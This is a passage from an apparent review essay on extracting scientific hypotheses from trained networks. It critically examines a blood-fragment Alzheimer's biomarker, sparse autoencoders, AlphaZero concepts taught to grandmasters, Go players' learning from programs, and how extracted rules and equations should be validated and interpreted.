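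They then tested the idea without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 resamples. They combined these in a simple statistical model and tested its predictions on 25 people from another study. They built models from other kinds of measurement in the same way. In the table, guessing scores 0.5, and the right-hand column gives the range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval).

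| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire's main claim is that fragment length generalises better than the biomarkers in earlier studies. With 25 people, the ranges for length and methylation are so wide that they overlap considerably, and the true score for length could be barely better than guessing. The resampling also protects less against chance results than it seems to, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. If a measurement separates the patients in this group by chance, it will tend to do so in most of the resamples.

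Goodfire acknowledges that the samples were small and that fragment length might be a shortcut. The researchers tried to reduce differences between batches of samples by ranking regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths, and the second group of patients makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the first study. Neither step rules out a difference that both studies share, such as clinics handling patients' blood differently from healthy volunteers' blood. Goodfire also reports that the combined model scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, and suggests that the model may be specific to Alzheimer's. A model that failed on samples from a new source would give the same result.

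The finding is also less novel than the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" suggests. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, and Goodfire claims that nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's. The study did narrow a very large number of possible signals to one that researchers can measure directly, which Goodfire says Prima Mente needed to validate biomarkers and move towards regulatory approval. Fragment length remains a promising hypothesis for now, because Goodfire reports no replication by anyone outside the two companies and says that validation in larger groups is still under way.

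### Genes that are active together

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. According to *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, such models recover the structure of known pathways and predict cell types. Biologists would most like to learn which genes regulate which others, and a natural place to look is the models' attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on one part of its input when processing another. A strong weight between two genes might mean that one regulates the other.

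*From Observation to Insight* describes a systematic study of these attention patterns, which found that they reflect which genes tend to be active together, not the causal pathways of regulation. Two genes can be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third gene switches on both. A second study had the models predict what happens in a cell when researchers disturb particular genes. A model that had learned how genes regulate one another should have an advantage at this task, but the foundation models did no better than simpler baselines.

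Attention in protein models looks much more informative. In one analysis described in *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strong attention weights linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Yet protein models also learn from what tends to occur together. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied how ESM-2 predicts structure and, as the title indicates, traced its predictions to such statistics.

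The difference probably lies in what produces the correlations. If two amino acids touch and one mutates, the other often has to change as well for the protein to keep working, so when two positions vary together across many species, that is good evidence of contact. Genes can be active together for many more reasons, so the same kind of learning reveals less about regulation. *From conservation scores to language models* warns that even for proteins, the match between attention and structure does not prove that a model relies on structure to make its predictions.

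### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, many researchers had come to doubt sparse autoencoders in general, mainly because of tests on language models, two large ones of which Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and others on sparse autoencoder features. The features gave no advantage, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better than sparse autoencoders did, including just asking a language model whether the concept was present. They also tried to make a model write about a chosen concept by turning up the matching feature, but ordinary prompting worked better. After these results, Google DeepMind's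 interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. The features can be expected to do worse on such tasks because they are an imperfect copy of the activations, and so give a classifier less information. Peng and colleagues think the method is much better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, an analyst may want to know what makes people click on a news headline, without having a list of possibilities to test. A sparse autoencoder supplies a searchable list with enough possibilities to be interesting.

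To study this question, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers wrote both that study and the position paper, so the position paper's argument rests partly on their own result. The position paper's other main example is from Anthropic, where researchers found that a language model's feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse that would end in that word. The Anthropic researchers confirmed by intervention that the model was planning its rhyme.

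Peng and colleagues also point out that errors matter less in discovery. A feature that is active on only some of the headlines that ask a question is a poor detector of questions. But once analysts have got the idea from it, they can label every headline themselves and check whether questions really get more clicks, without using the feature again. The biological results mostly fit this account. The prophage feature in Evo 2 did worse than a classifier trained for the job, while the features in Pleiades led Goodfire to a measurement that it could then test without the model. However, Adams and colleagues found that probes on sparse features were about as accurate as probes on ESM-2's own activations, and more accurate at predicting local structure such as helices. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may yet prove useful for known concepts.

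However, they call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar, as questions are to readers of headlines and fragment length is to cancer researchers. In such cases, people learn that a familiar concept matters somewhere new. An unmatched protein feature could be a harder case, because it might correspond to a concept that nobody has a word for. A language model can describe such a concept only in existing vocabulary, and people cannot label new examples by hand until they have learned to recognise what the examples have in common.

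## Extracting chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned each concept they had extracted from AlphaZero's activations into a set of chess puzzles. They used the puzzles to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players, then tested whether the players had become better at solving new puzzles of the same kind.

### Finding a concept vector

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had searched the network for concepts that people already knew. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had specified, so they started with AlphaZero's choices. Before each move, AlphaZero searches possible lines of play and chooses the one it rates best. The search also records lines that it rated lower or examined less. If the chosen line follows a plan, something should distinguish its positions from those in the rejected lines.

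Schut and colleagues assume that a concept vector can capture this difference. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. In practice, it is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the vector, a computer solves this problem:

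minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, which is T moves long. The list z⁻(t, j) comes from the same depth on a rejected line that branches off at move j. Schut and colleagues set J to T − 5 so that even the last rejected line is long enough to compare. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small leaves most weights at zero, which fits the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

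Suppose a layer had only three activations, and after the first move they were (4, 7, 2) on the chosen line and (4, 3, 5) on a rejected one. The first number is the same on both lines, so it can't distinguish them. The second is 4 higher on the chosen line, so a weight of 0.25 on it, with zeros elsewhere, puts the chosen line ahead by 1. A weight of −0.33 on the third number would give about the same lead, but 0.25 is closer to zero, so the computer picks the weight on the second number. If the second number were lower on the chosen line after the next move, this vector would fail and the computer would have to find another. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as printed, so an extra requirement is needed, such as a minimum lead.

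Each of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, while a single line of play gives comparatively few conditions for a vector to meet. With so many weights to adjust, the computer can probably find a vector for almost any position, including vectors that work only for that position. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept.

They had chosen these two layers by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, then counting how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions in one layer and 6,771 in the other, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues take the extra directions as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The gaps are only about 5% and 3%, and nobody knows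 how many of the extra directions correspond to an idea a player could use.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

To find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers compared two versions of it 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 60% of the points. They looked for concepts in positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

For each concept vector, they searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the vector gives the chosen line a higher score than a rejected one. They then picked a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to the final version's, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues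 link the figure to the 20% limit, so many of the rejected vectors may have represented concepts that weaker versions had already learned.

The students taught with prototypes learned the concepts faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the students who had trained on them. Some of what they learned was evidently general chess skill, and the prototypes may have been more instructive than average positions. A comparison with students taught a different concept would have shown how much of their improvement came from the particular concept.

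The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the main directions in the activations from human games, h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then measured how well each set could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The first term is the squared error left after fitting v as closely as possible with a weighted sum of k human directions, where the weights are βᵢ. The second term is the same error for k of AlphaZero's directions, with weights γᵢ. A positive score means AlphaZero's games express the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 17 would survive both filters.

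This score is more objective than asking players whether an idea looks new, but it measures what appears in games, which can differ from what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely play it because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. The comparison also relies entirely on AlphaZero's internal representations, so it can detect only differences that the network represents.

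### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

Schut and colleagues used prototypes as puzzles for the human test. In one, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The four participants had all held world championship titles of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. According to the study's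 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
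| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The 2025 version gives that player's second score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points is consistent with 7 of 16. Together, the players solved 13 puzzles before and 24 after, with Grandmaster 1 accounting for almost half of the gain.

### A concept that one player learned

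One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3.

The only difference is the black pawn on h6, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White wins nothing back immediately and continues bringing out pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice, which would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

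Another puzzle on the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this too, and after seeing the line called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural".

Chess players already knew about provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen and opening lines with a pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept combines such ideas in a new way, using short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains. But they say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They also linked the concept's vector to those of known concepts, including gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of what the concept is about, but nobody could use them to find AlphaZero's move.

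### Concepts that the players did not learn

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues say some concepts may be harder to teach, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and players can overthink. With four puzzles before the teaching and four after, these explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart.

Chance alone would produce many such results. A player who learned nothing and always had a one-in-three chance of solving a puzzle would do worse the second time on about a third of the concepts, and would solve at least two more puzzles on about one concept in eight. So a lower second score does not show that a concept is beyond human understanding, and the rise from zero to two on the bishop concept isn't much evidence that the grandmaster learned it.

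The combined result is stronger, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which estimates how far the average would typically stray by chance. That looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice 0.3, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. That includes the luck of getting easier puzzles in the third phase, since the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random.

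### What else could explain the gain

The players probably improved, but they may not have learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move is wrong, a grandmaster may just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway, so a few examples are less likely to influence them. This is reasonable, but the players had solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they had plenty of room to improve just by looking for stranger moves.

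A comparison group could have shown whether the concepts themselves helped the grandmasters, but the study describes none, although the researchers had included one when they taught the network. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) made such a comparison among people learning two basic chess tactics from moves recommended by a model. Some learners got no explanation with the moves, some got a placebo explanation, and some got an explanation they could act on. For the grandmasters, a fitting placebo would be AlphaZero's lines from equally surprising positions that had no concept in common. If players who studied these lines did just as well on the final puzzles, the concepts themselves would have contributed nothing.

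Schut and colleagues chose to use the players' limited time to try more concepts, since nobody could know beforehand which ones people could learn. They gave each player different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one player. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This rules out some lucky guesses, but someone still has to judge the reasoning. A player could also find another good move and get no credit. The scores therefore show only that the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. Because AlphaZero is so strong, they probably also chose better moves in these positions, but the study didn't test whether they won more games.

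One of the four players, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, may also have had an advantage in predicting AlphaZero, because he had already written papers on it with three members of the team. The preprint names the players, but the published scores are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which ones are his.

No one appears to have replicated the study with human players. The closest later work, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), probed chess transformers for six concepts that humans already know, such as control of the centre. It included 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, so that a model could not rely on memorised openings. AlphaZero's code and games are not public, but Schut and colleagues released the puzzles, and a strong open-source program uses the same design. Other researchers could therefore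 check AlphaZero's moves with a different program, or repeat the whole procedure with a comparison group.

### Learning from a program's moves alone

Even in this study, the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, as they would with any chess program, and never saw a concept vector. The extraction determined only which positions they saw. Whether the extraction was worthwhile depends on how much strong players can learn without it.

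Go provides the best evidence, because its players suddenly gained access to programs far stronger than themselves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes work by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual moves, which researchers usually measure by having a program estimate how much each move changes the player's chance of winning. Quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the new kind came out. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and within two years it levelled off about two points above where it had been before the release. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*.

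A second study in the review, by Shin and colleagues, had a natural comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs, and their play did not improve significantly, while the play of peers with access did. The soldiers presumably also had less time to practise, so access may not have been the only difference.

Players may have only memorised the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, across 300 years of human Go games, players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often from 2017 onwards, which suggests copying. Shin and colleagues' 2023 study of professional play suggests that they did more than memorise. Previously unplayed moves became more common after the new programs arrived, and greater novelty was associated with better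 decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites their finding that innovation in the opening increased markedly between 2018 and 2021. But a move that is new to human play can still come straight from a program, so novelty doesn't prove that players understood what they were doing.

Comparisons of play before and after AlphaGo can also credit it with changes that had already begun. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This complexity was fairly steady until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. This suggests that AlphaGo accelerated an existing change in style. It does not contradict the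 improvement that Choi and colleagues found after 2017, because the study measured complexity, not quality of play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human mistakes still accumulate through the late middlegame, which suggests that players' ability to handle complex positions has not kept up with their readiness to enter them.

The gains in Go and chess are not directly comparable. Two percentage points of move quality, averaged over whole games, may matter more to a professional than solving twice as many hard puzzles. The Go players also had years to learn and could enter any position into a program, try their own move and see the reply, whereas the grandmasters had an hour with fixed sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players explore the puzzles interactively in future.

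Professional Go players improved by studying the moves that programs played, which suggests that people can learn from a network without looking inside it. Extracting concepts might still make learning faster by picking out a few dozen positions on one theme from many games. It might also reveal themes that players would overlook because they look for what they already know. The experiment with the network student supports the idea that extraction makes learning faster, at least for machines. To test this in people, researchers could have two groups of players train for the same number of hours, one with puzzles sorted by extracted concepts and the other with free use of a strong program, and then test both on positions that neither group had seen.

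## Testing an extracted rule and fitting it to human theory

The grandmaster study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero plays better than any person, but a network trained on proteins or planets can be wrong about them, so researchers have to test the extracted rule itself. They can start with the easier tests, which check whether the network uses the rule and whether networks trained from new random starts also come to use it. The decisive test is harder because it needs independent data or an experiment that doesn't involve the network. Even if the rule passes, scientists still have to connect it with what they already know.

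### Whether the network uses the rule

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. Attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

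Suppose an analyst checks 10,000 features against a property unrelated to all of them. If each has a 5% chance of appearing to match, about 500 will. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, much as Simon and Zou did with their shuffled copy of ESM-2. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate that has a margin of error and must outperform specific alternatives.

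An explanation that passes this check may still describe information that the network contains but doesn't use. Hu and colleagues compare this to human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Researchers can intervene in a network to find out whether it uses the information.

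A successful intervention shows that a component matters, but not what it does. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately gets worse, yet birds recover their song after the same region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so it exaggerates the first region's contribution. In a language model, deleting a component can instead understate its contribution, because later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

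Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly what a component is supposed to do, then working out what should change and what should stay the same when it is altered. Suppose a direction in the activations is thought to represent the distance between two bodies, and the network computes gravity by Newton's law. Doubling the distance along that direction should then cut the predicted force to a quarter and leave the network's estimates of the masses unchanged. If the intervention only made the force less accurate, the result would fit many other accounts. The two accounts of how networks combine shuffles coexisted because researchers lacked a test that could distinguish them.

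One intervention is sometimes not enough. In mice, both halves of a brain area are active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover in time for the movement. Each half can evidently restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown. The apparent importance of a component can also depend on how researchers disrupt it and how they score the effect.

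### Whether the rule recurs after retraining

Two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can differ internally because training starts from random weights. Researchers can train several networks, repeat the extraction on each, and compare the results. A rule that appears in only one network may be an accident of that training run.

The comparison depends on what researchers expect to recur. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained from different starts can learn different individual features while covering the same region of activation space. For example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). None of the individual directions match, but both pairs span the same plane. Similarly, studies of language models have found that different components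 can carry out much the same overall algorithm for a task.

Recurrence shows that this kind of training on these data tends to produce the rule. It is not evidence that the rule is true of the world. For example, every network trained on the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH could learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

If equally accurate networks yield different rules, the extraction may have failed, or more than one rule may fit the data. The second case can be useful because researchers can look for inputs on which the networks disagree and measure what happens there.

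### Testing the rule without the network

Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model only as a source of hypotheses about the domain. The earlier tests make those hypotheses more precise. If researchers know which quantities the network combines, and how, they can derive predictions that would fail if the mechanism existed only in the model.

To test those predictions, researchers have to restate the mechanism in terms of things they can measure without the network. For example, they might replace "Feature 12 raises the score" with "very short DNA fragments are more common in patients' blood," which is a claim about patients. Goodfire did this when it replaced the features in Pleiades with plain measurements of fragment length.

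Hu and colleagues say the test should be independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model as well. It can use new data, an experiment or measurements specific to the field. New data should come from different instruments and different people, to expose shortcuts. An experiment can also separate things that usually occur together. In mathematics, a proof can settle the question, as it did for the theorem about knots.

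A rule that fails the first two tests may still be true. In the seed bank example, the botanist's ridge predicted germination even though the network did not use it. But a year of laboratory work costs far more than retraining most networks, so it makes sense to reserve it for rules that have passed the cheaper tests.

### The argument that interpretability describes only the model

Ingmar Posner, Anson Lei and Bernhard Schölkopf doubt that this route leads reliably to scientific explanations. Their argument in *From Observation to Insight* has four premises:

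1. A scientific explanation identifies a mechanism, which consists of things in the world and the activities by which they produce what people observe.
2. Training rewards a network for predicting well and leaves open how the network organises what it learns.
3. A network can therefore predict well without containing the mechanism.
4. Interpretability methods come after training and can reveal only what the network contains.

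They conclude that explanatory knowledge cannot simply be extracted from a trained network, and that developers have to encourage it during training by building networks out of reusable mechanisms.

The first premise rests on an old example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both calculations predict equally well, but only the first explains its result, because the pole causes the shadow. Training a network to predict one from the other does not require it to represent which is the cause.

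The second and fourth premises are hard to dispute. For the third, the paper relies on the failure of single-cell models to capture gene regulation and on the planetary transformer result, although later studies attribute that result partly to the test and the training. One clear case would be enough, since the premise is only that a model *can* predict well without capturing the mechanism.

The conclusion is too strong, because the premises show only that a network might not contain the mechanism, not that it never does. The paper mentions protein models whose features correspond to binding sites and structural motifs. Building mechanisms into a network wouldn't remove the need for outside tests, because its reusable parts could still be the wrong ones.

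Hu and colleagues accept that a science of models is not automatically a science of the world, but they think a faithful account of a model can still supply a hypothesis worth testing. If the hypothesis holds up in an experiment, it doesn't matter that coming from a network didn't guarantee it was true. Scientists already test hypotheses that come from analogies, accidents and hunches, which don't guarantee truth either.

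The disagreement is therefore largely about how often such hypotheses are true, and whether they are true more often than hypotheses from sources that take less work. In the retina study, five of 14 hypotheses passed two rounds of testing. That would be a good success rate in many fields, but the study didn't compare them with hypotheses from doctors who hadn't seen the network's maps.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 article that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a skin lesion is related to cancer, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if they can't see how it works. Without such evidence, a network that researchers have completely reverse-engineered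 may teach them nothing about its subject. Extracting a rule therefore makes a model less opaque, but reducing link uncertainty requires evidence from outside the model.

### Known laws in unfamiliar variables

A rule that holds in the world may turn out to be an old one. Suppose someone extracts from a network trained on circular orbits the rule that v²r is the same for every planet, where v is the planet's speed and r its distance from the Sun. In one period T the planet travels the circumference of its orbit, 2πr, so v = 2πr/T and

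v²r = 4π²r³/T²

If the left side is the same for every planet, so is r³/T², which is Kepler's third law. The algebra is easy once someone thinks of the substitution. It is much harder when the formula is written in coordinates that the network itself learned, as with the network Tan and colleagues trained on the Lorenz system.

A formula can also combine effects that are each familiar. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, imagine an experiment on a beam fixed at one end. A force F pushes on the free end, which moves by a distance u, and a regression program returns

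u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. An engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a long way. She will also notice that, once F exceeds λ₁/2λ₂, the formula predicts that pushing harder moves the beam less, and she won't trust it there. But she can do all this only because she already understands beams. The program has told her which known effects are present and how large they are, which is useful but not a new law.

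Rowan and Doostan then redefine F as the hours a student spends revising and u as the student's score relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what its two terms stand for, or whether the downturn at high F is real.

### Whether a short equation counts as understanding

Researchers who extract equations often assume that short equations are understandable. Rowan and Doostan tabulate 16 works on finding equations from data. By their account, all 16 treat brevity as part of what makes an equation interpretable, but only two also require the terms to have a physical meaning.

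Their main counterexample is an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid, at position x and time t:

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c

The left side of the equation is how fast the concentration changes at one place. On the right, the first term describes the flow carrying the substance along, the second describes the substance spreading out, and the third describes a chemical reaction. The fourth multiplies the concentration by how steeply it varies along the fluid. This term is as short as the others, and in this thought experiment the equation predicts new data well, but nobody knows of a process that would produce it.

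Rowan and Doostan argue that rejecting a term as a probable error because it is unfamiliar rules out discovery in advance. They also give the opposite case, a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material. It contains the logarithm of a product of three exponential expressions, so no one could see at a glance how it behaves, but its meaning is clear because stored energy is part of the theory of materials.

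They propose that an equation is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a gap that such a derivation leaves to measurement, such as the value of the gravitational constant. By this standard, Kepler's laws were not interpretable when he published the third in 1619, because he did not know why they held. They became interpretable about 70 years later, when Newton derived them.

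The definition captures something that brevity misses, but it makes the greatest discoveries uninterpretable, because nobody can derive the basic principles themselves. Rowan and Doostan accept this awkward result. Newton's contemporary Christiaan Huygens found gravitational attraction absurd, and physicists came to accept it through long familiarity. The definition also suits physics better than biology, which has fewer basic principles.

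It seems more useful to separate understanding a rule from being able to use it. An astronomer in 1650 could predict a planet's position from Kepler's laws without knowing why they worked. But a rule's usefulness doesn't prove that it describes what actually happens. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that astronomers predicted the planets for a thousand years with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, although planets don't move that way.

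Rowan and Doostan prefer short equations to long ones because someone may later find a derivation for a short one. A derivation is very unlikely to end in the thousands of nested operations of a neural network. But a short equation doesn't show how to find its derivation. Scientists knew the simple equations for the pressure and volume of gases for decades before they could explain them by the motion of molecules.

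### Several models that fit the same data

In neuroscience, an odd term in a set of equations later turned out to have a physical basis. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), an essay Anthropic published in November, discusses how AI is changing the way scientists build and interpret models. Its main example, according to a summary in the Russian technology press (*ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели*, 2026), is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for nerve impulses. To match their measurements, Hodgkin and Huxley had to raise one variable to the fourth power. They guessed that several charged particles must move before a channel in the cell's membrane will open. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel consists of four identical protein parts around a central pore.

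Hodgkin and Huxley's model fit the data well and came with a plausible explanation, but the fit alone could not show that the explanation was correct. Macke and colleagues stress that a model can reproduce the observations accurately and still be wrong about the mechanism. Even when the equations are fixed, different constants can fit the same recordings equally well but lead to different predictions. One remedy is simulation-based inference, in which a computer runs the equations with many different constants, perhaps 100,000 times for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and trains a network to infer from a recording which constants could have produced it. This gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best one.

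They recommend the same approach for the equations. Researchers, or AI agents working for them, should keep a set of models that all fit the data. If every model in the set predicts the same result for a new intervention, that prediction has firmer support than it would from any one model. If the predictions differ, researchers know which experiment to do next. The approach can't help if the right explanation is missing from the set. There is little evidence so far that AI systems can build good sets for new phenomena, since developers have mostly tested them on problems whose answers scientists already knew.

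### Concepts without a word

The formulas so far all use quantities that people can name, but a network may rely on a concept people have no word for. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* predicts that this will become common as AI systems make more discoveries of their own, because they have no intrinsic reason to stay within human categories. It treats this as a separate problem from seeing how a network computes, since scientists might see every step of a computation and still not understand the result.

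John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for talking with and about AI models. As a demonstration, they added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. People could then use the word in a prompt to control the length of the model's answers. In later work, Hewitt, Kim and others asked models to describe such words, then tested each description by using it in place of the word. Some of the descriptions that worked on the model seemed unrelated to the concept to human readers. A person can therefore use a word to control a model without knowing how the model interprets it.

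These experiments mostly taught human concepts to models, while extraction has to teach models' concepts to people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Kim, who was also one of the researchers in the grandmaster study, borrows the "zone of proximal development" from education for this purpose. The zone covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. If a machine concept lies within it, people may learn the concept from examples and name it afterwards. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is difficult to judge how completely. A scientific concept learned this way would also need a definition precise enough for others to test.

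### Rules that are too long to hold in mind

Some of what a network has learned may not fit into any rule that a person can remember. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise this objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They start from tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell". A driver who picks one parking space over the next usually can't fully explain why, because many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a large network's decisions to be any simpler.

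They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They suggest that if such an explanation were complete, developers could probably replace the model with something much smaller. Any real explanation will leave things out, mostly unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

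This argument is strong against hoping for a complete explanation of a large model, but weaker against extracting one rule at a time. Some networks are far larger than their task requires, like the one that learned clock arithmetic. Omissions also sometimes help, as they did when the dark-matter formula did better than the network on denser halos. Physicists looking for a general relationship can often ignore the unusual cases, but people who need to know when the model will fail have to consider them.

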